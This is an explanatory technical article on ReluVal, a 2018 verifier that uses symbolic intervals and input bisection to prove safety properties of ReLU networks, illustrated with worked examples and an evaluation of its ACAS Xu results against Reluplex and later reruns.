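# ReluVal: Symbolic Interval Analysis for Proving Neural Network Safety Properties

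## What was ReluVal built to prove, and why was it hard?

ReluVal is a verifier, a program that checks whether a neural network's output can leave stated limits while its inputs stay within stated ranges. Each run ends with a proof that this cannot happen, a specific input for which it does, or a timeout. Shiqi Wang, Kexin Pei, Justin Whitehouse, Junfeng Yang and Suman Jana of Columbia University presented ReluVal at the USENIX Security Symposium in Baltimore in August 2018, in a paper called *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. The leading verifier of the time, Reluplex, solved systems of equations and inequalities. ReluVal instead passes whole ranges of numbers through the network, which takes far less computation but, in its simplest form, is far too imprecise to prove much.

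The networks in question are feedforward ReLU networks. Such a network is a chain of layers. Each neuron takes the values of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through an activation function. Here that function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Written for a whole layer at once, with W for the weights and B for the biases:

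V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_{i−1} + B_i)

The output layer has no ReLU. Training fixes the weights and biases, so a verifier only has to analyze one unchanging function. That function is fairly simple once we know which ReLUs are active (z positive), because only multiplication by constants and addition remain. Verification is hard because different inputs activate different neurons, and there are a great many possible activation patterns.

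A safety property of such a network consists of a box of allowed inputs, given by a range for each input variable, and a condition on the output. Albarghouthi (2021), in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls these the precondition and the postcondition. The property holds if every input in the box gives an output that meets the condition, and any input in the box whose output fails it is a counterexample. Wang and colleagues use the term "security properties" because they picture an attacker who may choose any input in the box, for example by flying a hostile aircraft at any speed between 0 and 500 mph. The property sets no condition on the hidden neurons, and even the network's designer would struggle to say what value a given one should have.

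### The ACAS Xu networks and property 1

ReluVal's main test case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells the aircraft that carries it, the "ownship", how to respond to another aircraft, the "intruder". It can give five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

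The ACAS Xu networks are 45 small networks that produce these advisories. Each takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, for a total of 300 ReLUs, and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers picked nine values between 0 and 100 seconds.

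Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks, and Wang and colleagues reused them. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship:

- distance to the intruder: at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km)
- ownship speed: at least 1,145 feet per second (about 1,260 km/h)
- intruder speed: at most 60 feet per second (about 66 km/h)
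- condition on the output: the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1,500

The two angles may take any value. Since low scores are good, the condition means that "clear of conflict" must never score too badly when there is little danger. A network that satisfies property 1 could still advise a turn, if the turn scored lower.

The ACAS Xu networks approximate a very large table of decisions that the system's designers computed in advance. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the original table at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after thinning by a factor of 180, it took more than 2 GB, while they estimated that older certified avionics could hold less than 120 MB. A neural network that approximates the table needs about a thousandth of the space. Katz and colleagues describe the 45 networks, which together take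 less than 3 MB, as an "early prototype" and a potential replacement for the table.

The ReluVal paper's introduction makes the 45 networks sound much closer to service than they were. Wang and colleagues write that ACAS Xu uses neural networks to choose its actions, that NASA and the FAA tested it successfully, and that more than 30,000 passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide are due to receive it, along with the US Navy's fleets. Most of this does not apply to the networks. According to Julian and colleagues, the version meant for large passenger and cargo aircraft is a sibling system, ACAS Xa, while Xu is for unmanned aircraft. The NASA flight test took place in 2014, two years before the first paper on compressing the table with neural networks. The Navy did plan to fit ACAS Xu to a fleet of drones, but that plan did not depend on the system using neural networks. The FAA (2026), the US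 aviation regulator, dates the performance standards for ACAS Xu to December 2020, more than two years after ReluVal appeared.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) state in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the operational system relies on certified lookup tables. They also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed on 92 to 99 percent of states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 percent of states where the tables give a turn. This is a poor result in the states that matter most, though some of the disagreement may come from a change of table. Boniol and colleagues worked with five tables of nearly 90 million states each, whereas Julian and colleagues describe a grid of 120 million points in all and report that one of their networks kept 90 to 94 percent of the turning advisories.

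So a proof about these networks applies only to a prototype, and only to its single decisions, whereas a collision results from many decisions in a row. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that no proof rules out collisions for aircraft steered by the 45 networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a simulated encounter in which the ownship has already cleared the intruder's path, but the networks advise a turn that leads to a near mid-air collision. The networks are still a reasonable test for a verifier because they are small, they do a recognisable job, and people can say in advance what some of their answers should be.

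### Why testing does not settle the matter

Testing alone can't prove property 1, because the inputs are continuous and any finite set of tests leaves gaps. A grid with 100 values per input would take ten billion runs for each network, and a violation could still lie between grid points. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier certification effort that ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they judge insufficient for the networks.

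Adversarial attacks are a more directed way to search. They typically start from some input and follow the network's gradient (the direction in which the output changes fastest) towards a violation of the safety property. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the input the attack found. But failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is safe, because a better attack or different starting points might still reveal a violation.

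A verifier is sound if it never declares a violated property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. Achieving both is harder, and a verifier that does so can still take a very long time to reach an answer.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex searches for a counterexample in a way that also shows when none exists. For property 1, a counterexample is an input in the box that gives a "clear of conflict" score above 1,500. Apart from the ReLUs, all the constraints are linear, and the simplex method is a standard tool for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. It repeatedly picks a variable that is out of bounds, moves it back, and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. It stops when every variable is within bounds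 or when it is clear that no solution exists.

Katz and colleagues extended this method to ReLUs. They give each neuron two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after, and these values can temporarily violate the ReLU relation. Their example is a tiny network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They check whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1.

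1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two hidden neurons, so the first neuron's "after" value must rise to 0.5 as well.
3. That neuron's "before" value is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
4. The "before" value equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's "before" value becomes −0.5 and its "after" value stays at 0, as it should.

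Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex never had to handle a neuron's active and inactive cases separately.

Repairing a ReLU can push another variable out of bounds, and repairing that variable can break the ReLU again. After five repairs of the same neuron, Reluplex therefore splits the problem into a case where the neuron is active and its two variables are equal, and a case where it is inactive and its "after" value is zero. The neuron's constraint is linear in each case, but Reluplex must rule out both cases to prove the property, and each may need further splits. With n undecided neurons there can be 2^n cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network.

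Probably no algorithm can verify every ReLU network quickly. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) equals 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network that combines enough of these expressions can encode any puzzle of the type known as 3-SAT, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every such puzzle too.

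Reluplex usually avoids this worst case because each split tightens the bounds on other neurons, often enough to show that they can only be active or only inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the rest. On property 1, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, far below the maximum of 300. Even so, Reluplex needed 1,522,384 splits for the 41 networks on which it proved the property. General-purpose solvers did worse. Katz and colleagues tried five of them on eight much simpler problems about two of the networks, with four hours for each problem. Two solved none and the best solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight.

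Reluplex is sound and complete in theory, but the program uses floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors, because exact fractions would be much too slow. It checks how much error has accumulated and resets its equations if the error grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) traces the field's methods to reachability analysis, optimization and search. Reluplex combines optimization with search. ReluVal starts from reachability analysis. It computes a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from the input box, then checks whether that set stays within the limits.

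The simplest such set is an interval, and interval arithmetic is calculation with intervals in place of numbers. A ReLU network needs only three rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- w · [a, b] = [wa, wb] if the weight w is positive, and [wb, wa] if it is negative
- ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

Applying these rules layer by layer, starting from the input box, gives an interval for each score. This takes a single pass through the network, with no case splits and little more computation than running the network on two inputs. Under these rules, shrinking an input interval never moves either end of the output interval outward, and an input interval that contains a single point gives exactly the network's output at that point. The interval for the whole box must therefore contain the output for every point in it. If the upper end of the "clear of conflict" interval is at most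 1,500, property 1 holds, but a higher upper end does not disprove it.

Wang and colleagues believed ReluVal was the first system to use interval arithmetic to obtain guarantees about neural networks. Albarghouthi lists it as one of several papers that applied interval arithmetic, which was already decades old, to the problem in 2018.

But suppose the upper end comes out at 1,600. Then we have learned nothing. Perhaps some input really does score 1,600, or perhaps the interval is merely too wide. It often is too wide, and Wang and colleagues show why with a very small example. Feed x to two neurons, let one compute 2x and the other −x, and add the results. The output is 2x − x, which is just x, so for x in [0, 1] it lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives

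[0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]

which is three times as wide. To reach the lower end, −1, the first neuron would need x = 0 and the second would need x = 1. No single input does both. Yet by the time the two intervals meet, nothing in them records that they came from the same x, and the calculation allows for every combination. This looseness is called the dependency problem. If the property to prove were "the output is never below −0.5", it would be true, and plain interval arithmetic could not prove it. Albarghouthi has a starker example: −x + x is always zero, but for x in [0, 1] the interval is [−1, 1].

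This problem occurs throughout an ACAS Xu network. All 50 neurons in the first hidden layer depend on the same five inputs, but interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated when it computes the range of each neuron in the second layer, and four more hidden layers follow. Wang and colleagues concede that the resulting range is too wide to be useful for checking any safety property. ReluVal therefore carries formulas in terms of the inputs along with the numbers (symbolic intervals) and, where that is not enough, cuts the input box into smaller pieces (bisection).

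## How does ReluVal turn an input range into a proof?

Wang and colleagues explain their method with a network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are x, the distance to an intruder, and y, the intruder's angle of approach. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the output is at most 20 when x is in [4, 6] and y is in [1, 5].

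Plain interval arithmetic fails here because of the dependency problem. It gives [11, 27] for the first neuron and [5, 11] for the second. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the output interval is

[11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22]

The output can't actually reach 22, because the first neuron's value would have to come from x = 6 and y = 5 and the second's from x = 4 and y = 1. But the interval extends past 20, so it doesn't prove that the output stays within that limit.

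### Symbolic intervals

ReluVal carries each neuron's formula forward and puts in the input ranges only when it needs a number. In the small network, the output's formula is

(2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y

The smallest value of x + 2y in the box is 4 + 2 = 6 and the largest is 6 + 10 = 16. So the output's exact range is [6, 16], and the property holds.

The largest value of a linear formula over a box is easy to find because each input contributes separately. ReluVal takes the top of an input's range if its coefficient is positive and the bottom if the coefficient is negative. A network without ReLUs would be one linear formula, and this calculation would give its exact range.

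With ReLUs, a single linear formula is often not enough. ReluVal therefore keeps two for each neuron: a lower formula that never exceeds the neuron's value anywhere in the box, and an upper formula that never falls below it. This pair is the neuron's symbolic interval. To get from one layer to the next, ReluVal separates the positive weights W₊ from the negative weights W₋:

- new upper formula = W₊ · (old upper formulas) + W₋ · (old lower formulas) + bias
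- new lower formula = W₊ · (old lower formulas) + W₋ · (old upper formulas) + bias

The formulas swap places under a negative weight because the new neuron's value is then largest when the old neuron's value is smallest.

Next comes the ReLU. Liu and colleagues, who reimplemented ReluVal for their survey, set out the rule in three cases:

- **Always off.** The upper formula is zero or less everywhere in the box. Both formulas become 0.
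- **Always on.** The lower formula is zero or more everywhere in the box. Both formulas stay as they are.
- **Undecided.** Neither of these holds. The lower formula becomes 0. The upper formula stays only if it is never negative in the box. Otherwise ReluVal replaces it with its largest value, a plain number.

ReLU(x − y), with x and y both in [0, 1], shows why the undecided case needs that condition. The difference x − y runs from −1 to 1, so the neuron is undecided. We can't keep x − y as an upper bound, because at x = 0 and y = 1 it equals −1 while the ReLU gives 0. ReluVal uses the largest value of x − y, 1, as the upper bound, and the neuron's symbolic interval becomes [0, 1]. Wang and colleagues call this step concretization. The bound is correct but no longer depends on x or y.

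This loosens the bounds in the next layer. Suppose that layer computes x − ReLU(x − y), which is the smaller of x and y and so lies in [0, 1]. ReluVal now has x − 1 as the lower formula and x as the upper one, which gives the wider range [−1, 1] because the dependency problem has returned. If this neuron has a ReLU of its own, that ReLU is undecided too, but this time the upper formula, x, is never negative in the box. ReluVal therefore keeps x and replaces only the lower formula with 0, which gives [0, x].

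In the first hidden layer, the upper and lower formulas are always identical, so ReluVal always discards both when a neuron is undecided. Later verifiers use a sloping line as the upper bound for undecided neurons, which preserves some of the dependence on the inputs.

### Bisection and the full loop

When the output interval is too wide to settle the property, ReluVal cuts the input box in two and analyses each half separately. This helps even with plain intervals instead of formulas. Wang and colleagues bisect y in the small network and get plain output intervals of [2, 16] for y in [1, 3] and [6, 20] for y in [3, 5]. Neither output interval goes above 20, so the property holds for the whole box.

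Symbolic intervals gain from bisection for another reason: a ReLU that is undecided in a large box is often always on or always off in a smaller one. *ReluDiff* (2020), a paper on comparing two similar networks, has a good example. Take

ReLU(5a) + ReLU(2b) − ReLU(b)

with a in [1, 3] and b in [−1, 1]. The two ReLUs that depend on b are undecided, and the output interval is [4, 17]. Now cut b at zero. In the upper half both ReLUs are on, and their difference is 2b − b = b. In the lower half both are off, and their difference is 0. The two halves give [5, 16] and [5, 15], so the output lies in [5, 16], which is exact. Once every ReLU in a box is decided, the network is linear there and symbolic intervals make no error at all. ReluVal can therefore often stop while its boxes are still fairly large.

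The whole procedure is a loop over a list of boxes, which at first contains only the full input box:

1. Take a box from the list and compute the output interval with symbolic intervals.
2. If the interval meets the property's condition, drop the box, since the property holds there.
3. If not, run the network on the midpoint of the box. If the output violates the property, stop and report that input as a counterexample.
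4. If the midpoint is fine, cut one input's range in half and add both smaller boxes to the list.
5. When the list is empty, report the property as proved. If the number of rounds reaches a preset limit first, report a timeout.

Users can also set ReluVal to continue after it finds a counterexample, to separate the safe parts of the input box from the unsafe ones.

The midpoint test is crude. ReluVal could sample more points, and its paper mentions sampling a few at random, but Liu and colleagues found that the original program checks only the midpoint. ReluVal finds counterexamples mainly because the intervals rule out boxes that can't contain one.

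### Which input to cut

Bisecting the wrong input can waste a lot of effort. If we bisect x instead of y in the small network, plain intervals give output ranges of [1, 20] and [2, 21]. The second range is still too wide to prove the property.

ReluVal uses influence analysis to choose which input's range to split. It scores each input by estimating how strongly the input affects the output and multiplying that by the width of the input's range. The estimate comes from the gradient, which ReluVal calculates by working backwards from the output through the weights. An active ReLU passes the gradient on unchanged, and an inactive one sets it to zero. An undecided ReLU could do either, so ReluVal multiplies the gradient by the interval [0, 1]. This gives a range of possible gradients for the whole input box, and the score uses the largest absolute value in that range.

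In the small network, the output x + 2y has gradient 1 for x and 2 for y. The range of x has width 2, and the range of y has width 4. Multiplying gradient by width gives x a score of 1 × 2 = 2 and y a score of 2 × 4 = 8, so ReluVal splits the range of y.

If we change the property to "at most 15", which is false, the same loop finds a counterexample. The interval [6, 16] doesn't settle the property, and the midpoint, x = 5 and y = 3, gives 11, so ReluVal cuts the range of y in half. The output never exceeds 12 in the lower half, so ReluVal drops that half and continues with the upper one. After five cuts it reaches the box with x in [5.5, 6] and y in [4.5, 5], where the midpoint gives 15.25 and violates the property.

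A further shortcut would have found the violation at once. If an input's gradient has the same sign throughout the box, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases, so the output's extremes are at the ends of the input's range. ReluVal then replaces the range with its two endpoints instead of cutting it. In the small network both gradients are always positive, so the output reaches its maximum of 16 at x = 6 and y = 5. For a property that compares two of the network's scores, the difference between the scores must only rise or only fall as the input increases, and it isn't enough for each score to do so.

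The influence score is only a rule of thumb. In the *ReluDiff* example, a scores 5 × 2 = 10 and b scores at most 2 × 2 = 4, so the rule would cut a first. But cutting a doesn't narrow the overall interval, because the error comes entirely from b. The monotonicity shortcut helps here because the gradient for a is always 5, so ReluVal can fix a at its endpoints and cut b. A poor choice of input never makes a proof wrong, but it can make the search much longer.

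### Parallel workers and rounding

The boxes don't depend on each other, so different processor cores can work on them at the same time. Wang and colleagues see this as a major advantage over solvers such as Reluplex, which are hard to run in parallel. But some boxes need many more cuts than others, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. In early versions, most workers sat idle while a few finished the hardest boxes. Starting a new thread for every box would also have taken too much time. ReluVal therefore looks for the parts of the search likely to go deepest and divides them among the workers as it runs.

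Like Reluplex, ReluVal has to cope with rounding errors. Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose interval is [0.00000001, 0.00000002] on a machine that keeps only seven decimal places. Both ends become 0. If the next weight is 1,000, the interval should be [0.00001, 0.00002], but the machine gives [0, 0], which does not contain the true value. ReluVal avoids this with outward rounding, which always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The intervals become slightly wider but still contain the true values. ReluVal uses 32-bit numbers, which Wang and colleagues found precise enough for the ACAS Xu networks.

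Outward rounding is safe only if it widens each bound by at least the rounding error accumulated in that bound. A neuron in an ACAS Xu network typically adds up 50 products, each with its own rounding error, and Wang and colleagues don't say how much they widen the bounds.

### Why the proofs are sound

Adding formulas and multiplying them by weights introduces no error, and the ReLU rule can only raise the upper bound or lower the lower bound, so the output interval for a box contains every output the network can produce from that box. The two halves of a bisected box cover the whole box, so if ReluVal has ruled out a violation in every remaining box, no input can violate the property. ReluVal checks counterexamples by running the network on them.

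Wang and colleagues show that a symbolic interval is never wider than the one from plain interval arithmetic. Plain interval arithmetic always bounds a sum by adding the largest values of its parts, and the sum's actual largest value cannot exceed that total. At worst, concretization gives a neuron the interval that the plain method would have used.

### How fast the bounds tighten

A sound verifier can still run forever, so Wang and colleagues also prove that repeated cutting makes the error as small as we like. Suppose we cut every input's range into N equal parts, bound each small box and combine the results. Then

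excess width ≤ 2L · w(X) / N

The excess width is how much wider the combined interval is than the true output range, and w(X) is the width of the widest input range. L is a Lipschitz constant, which means the output interval for any box is at most L times as wide as the box's widest side.

Each small box has sides of at most w(X)/N, so its output interval is at most L · w(X)/N wide. That interval contains at least one true output, so neither end can lie further than L · w(X)/N from the true range. The bound has a factor of 2 because the interval has two ends. Wang and colleagues take this result from a textbook on interval analysis. *(Extended) Interval Analysis* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) contains a computer-checked proof that interval splitting converges under the same two conditions, a Lipschitz constant and intervals that never grow when the box shrinks.

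The theorem is right, but it promises less than the ReluVal paper makes of it. Wang and colleagues argue that stable networks have low Lipschitz constants and that ReluVal should therefore converge faster on them. That would follow if L measured how sharply the network itself can change. But L measures how quickly the *intervals* widen, which can be very different. In the small network, if both inputs have ranges of width w, the true output x + 2y varies by at most 3w. Plain intervals give widths of 5w and 2w for the hidden neurons and 7w for the output, so L is 7. For an extreme case, take

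ReLU(x) − ½ · ReLU(2x)

This is zero for every x, so the network is perfectly stable, yet L is 2. Positive and negative weights cancel in the network but not in the interval calculation, and each additional layer can widen the gap.

The number of boxes is a bigger problem. The bound requires cutting every input's range into N pieces, so d inputs give N^d small boxes. The formula in the paper uses a single index from 1 to N for all the inputs together, so it appears to need only N boxes. With two inputs and N = 2, that formula would cover only two of the four quarters of the box. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, N = 10 gives 100,000 boxes, and each halving of the error bound multiplies that number by 32. For a small image with 784 pixels, halving every range once would give 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

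ReluVal usually does much better than this, because it splits only the boxes where the property is still undecided, and its symbolic intervals may be exact long before the boxes are tiny. MaxSens, another verifier, divides the whole input box into a grid, and Liu and colleagues note in their survey that it scales poorly with the number of inputs. In the worst case, ReluVal faces the same growth.

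### When ReluVal never reaches an answer

ReluVal may never reach an answer, even with unlimited time. One example is the network that always outputs zero, with x in [−1, 2] and the property "the output is at most 0". The property holds, but with no margin. On any box with zero in its interior, both ReLUs are undecided and ReluVal's upper bound equals the box's right end, which is positive. Bisection cuts at 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, but never exactly at zero. One box therefore always has zero in its interior, and ReluVal can neither prove it safe nor find a violation in it, however small it gets. Monotonicity doesn't help, because the range of possible gradients is [−1, 1]. If the property is relaxed to "at most 0.01", seven cuts are enough.

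In exact arithmetic and with unlimited time, ReluVal would prove any property that holds with some margin. It would also find a counterexample to any false "at most" property. Because the network is continuous, a violation at one input means violations at all nearby inputs, and some midpoint eventually falls among them. ReluVal may never reach an answer only when a property is true but has no margin. Outward rounding makes such cases slightly more common because it can push an exact bound just past the limit. ReluVal is therefore sound but not strictly complete. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a later method that also combines symbolic intervals with cuts to the input box. It acknowledges that the method is not complete for ReLU networks, although the method tightens bounds quickly when there are few inputs.

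### How much each part contributes

Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67 percent compared with plain interval arithmetic. They also measured how much each component reduced the depth of the search, meaning the number of cuts between the full input box and a final small one, and the running time:

| Component | Reduction in greatest depth | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in running time |
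|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Influence analysis | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Symbolic intervals made ReluVal about 10,000 times faster, influence analysis about 25 times and monotonicity about 1.2 times. The savings in time are much larger than those in depth because each level of cuts can double the number of boxes. For example, if every branch of a search went 43 levels deep, reducing the depth by 10.85 percent would remove between four and five levels and about 96 percent of the boxes.

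These figures clearly show that symbolic intervals matter most, but they are hard to interpret more precisely. The table's caption gives plain interval analysis as the baseline, while the text compares influence analysis with cutting the inputs in a fixed order. Several of the reductions in the text are also "up to" the stated figure, which suggests best cases, but the time savings are averages according to the caption.

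## What did ReluVal establish about ACAS Xu, and how much faster was it than Reluplex?

ReluVal reached a definite answer on every ACAS Xu problem in its paper, including some that Reluplex had failed to settle. It was faster than Reluplex on all fifteen properties, by between 5 percent and more than 24,000-fold. The paper gives the speedup as "200 times on average", but no standard average of its results produces that figure.

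### The fifteen properties

Wang and colleagues took ten properties from the Reluplex paper and wrote five more. Property 1 applies to all 45 networks, properties 3 and 4 to 42 each, and property 2 to 34. The remaining eleven apply to one or two networks each. This makes 176 separate problems, but the ReluVal paper gives only one total time per property.

The new properties are similar to the old ones. Property 14, for example, requires a strong right turn when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left, and it covers two networks whose previous advisory was a strong turn. Property 11 adds almost nothing, because a proof of property 5 also proves it. Property 5 requires "strong right" to score better than every other advisory, and property 11 requires it to score better than "clear of conflict" for the same network and inputs.

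Wang and colleagues ran both programs on the same hardware, but their descriptions of it differ. The abstract mentions a machine with 8 cores, while the section on implementation mentions a server with 16 cores and 256 GB of memory. The time limit for Reluplex also varied from property to property. These five rows show how uneven the results were:

| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speedup |
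|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, slow intruder; "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | over 443,561 (timeout) | 14,603 | over 30 |
| 2: same inputs; "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1.05 |
| 3: intruder straight ahead and approaching; the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 1.8 |
| 6: distant intruder; the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | 220,331 | 46.6 | 4,729 |
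| 12: same inputs as property 1; the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | 2,556 | 0.104 | 24,580 |

The abstract highlights property 1, which ReluVal proved in about four hours, while Reluplex ran for more than five days without a conclusive result. Both times are totals over 45 networks. Reluplex had already proved the property for 41 of them in its original experiments, so ReluVal's new contribution was proving it for the remaining four.

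### What the answers were

According to the paper's introduction, ReluVal can provide "formal guarantees for all 15 properties". This means that ReluVal reached an answer for every property, which could be a proof that the property holds or a counterexample. The results table lists only times, so it doesn't show which properties hold.

In their next paper, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), Wang, Pei and colleagues ran ReluVal's successor, Neurify, on the same fifteen properties. They found that the property held in 141 cases and was violated in 37, with no timeouts. The total of 178 matches the 176 problems above plus two networks that the ReluVal paper had left out of property 2.

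Nearly all the violations must concern property 2. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, tested this property on all 45 networks and found that 39 violate it. These include 34 of the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, the group the property was meant for. The Reluplex team had found most of these violations a year before ReluVal and judged them acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn advisory, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

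The remaining three violations are of other properties. One is of property 8, which requires the network to continue with "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict" when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the vertical separation is large. The Reluplex team had found a counterexample to this property too. It confirmed a mismatch, already seen in simulations, between the network and the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain the network.

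Another is probably property 12, which had the 24,580-fold speedup. For the same inputs, property 12 requires "clear of conflict" to have the best score, while property 2 requires only that it not have the worst. So a proof of property 12 for any network also proves property 2 for it. Property 12 concerns network 3_3 (the digits stand for the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation). When Yang and colleagues ran ReluVal on this network, it needed 6,166 seconds to prove property 2. ReluVal's tenth-of-a-second result for property 12 is therefore unlikely to be a proof, and more likely a counterexample found almost at once.

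ReluVal showed that property 1 holds on all 45 networks and that properties 3 and 4 hold on all 42 networks to which they apply. It also settled property 7, which requires that one network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex had timed out on this property, and ReluVal took about two and a half hours, but the results table doesn't show whether the property holds.

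### Where does "200 times" come from?

The paper words its claim in two ways. The abstract says that ReluVal outperforms Reluplex "by 200 times on average", while the evaluation says that "on average" it achieves "up to" a 200-fold speedup. It doesn't explain how to calculate either figure. The fifteen rows of the results table give these averages:

- **Total time:** Reluplex took 1,513,100 seconds in all and ReluVal 177,844, which is 8.5 times less.
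- **Median speedup:** 107.
- **Geometric mean** (the usual average for ratios): just under 120.
- **Arithmetic mean:** about 2,300.

The total depends heavily on property 2, which took two thirds of ReluVal's time and on which the two programs were almost equally fast. The arithmetic mean depends even more heavily on property 12, which Reluplex settled in 43 minutes. Without it, the mean falls from about 2,300 to about 720. The median is probably the fairest guide to a typical property, but it depends on who chose the properties. The median speedup is only 31 for the ten from the Reluplex paper, compared with 598 for the five that Wang and colleagues added.

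The averages above may be too low, because Reluplex timed out on properties 1, 7, 13 and 14, which makes those four speedups lower bounds. Property 8 may be a fifth case, since Reluplex's time there is 43,200.01 seconds, almost exactly twelve hours. A geometric mean of 200 can't be ruled out, but the table doesn't show it.

Extra processor cores may explain part of the speedup. Reluplex ran on a single core, at least in the version that Yang and colleagues used, while ReluVal can spread its boxes over all the cores of a machine. Wang and colleagues don't say how many cores ReluVal used for the results table. If it used all 8 or 16, the extra cores alone could account for the whole 8.5-fold drop in total time, but not for speedups in the hundreds or thousands. It is fair to count parallel running as an advantage of the method, but someone paying for every core would save much less.

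### Reruns by a rival group

The best outside check comes from a group at Vanderbilt University that published two comparisons in 2020. Both papers promote the group's own verifiers, so the group had no obvious reason to favor ReluVal. Yang and colleagues tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, with a limit of five hours per problem. They ran ReluVal on eight processors and Reluplex without parallel processing. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, repeated the tests of properties 3 and 4 with four cores.

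| Property | Reluplex, rerun (seconds) | ReluVal, 8 processors | ReluVal, 4 cores | ReluVal, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 462,208 | 467 | not reported | 14,603 |
| 2 | over 153,292 | 28,019 | not reported | 117,243 |
| 3 | 28,454 | 759 | 416 | 19,019 |
| 4 | 11,880 | 56 | 27 | 442 |

With eight processors, ReluVal was more than 990 times faster than Reluplex on property 1, more than 5 times faster on property 2, 37 times faster on property 3 and 212 times faster on property 4. The first two figures are lower bounds because Reluplex timed out on 17 of the 45 networks for property 1 and on two networks for property 2. If we divide all four figures by eight to remove any possible gain from parallel running, ReluVal is still well ahead on properties 1, 3 and 4, but we can't tell which tool is faster on property 2.

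The two papers' Reluplex times for properties 3 and 4 agree to the second, so the group almost certainly measured them once and reported them in both. The ReluVal times differ, and oddly ReluVal was faster with four cores than with eight processors. Both sets of tests ran on an Intel Core i7-6700, which has four physical cores that appear to the operating system as eight. Running eight workers on it may have slowed ReluVal down.

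ReluVal did much better in these reruns than in its own paper, and none of the papers explains why. The Reluplex times are similar in both places, but in the reruns, which used only a desktop computer, ReluVal was 31 times faster on property 1 and 25 times faster on property 3 than in its own paper. The public program may have improved in the meantime. The rerun times are close to those that Wang and colleagues reported for Neurify (459 seconds on property 1, 601 on property 3 and 55 on property 4), and for the same paper they built a version of ReluVal with Neurify's tighter bounds. If the Vanderbilt group downloaded something like that version, its results are weaker evidence about the method as first published.

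#### Property 2 in detail

ReluVal looks ordinary on property 2 because three of the 45 networks, 3_3, 4_2 and 5_3, together took it 27,532 seconds, or 98 percent of its total time. Yang and colleagues report that it found a counterexample in less than a second on 32 of the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, while Reluplex often needed minutes or hours on the same networks.

Two of the three are safe, so ReluVal had to rule out a violation in every part of the input box. The third, 5_3, has a violation, but ReluVal took 13,524 seconds to find it. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, found one in 274 seconds when it also split the input range. If the unsafe region is very small, ReluVal has to divide the input into very small boxes before the midpoint of one lands in that region.

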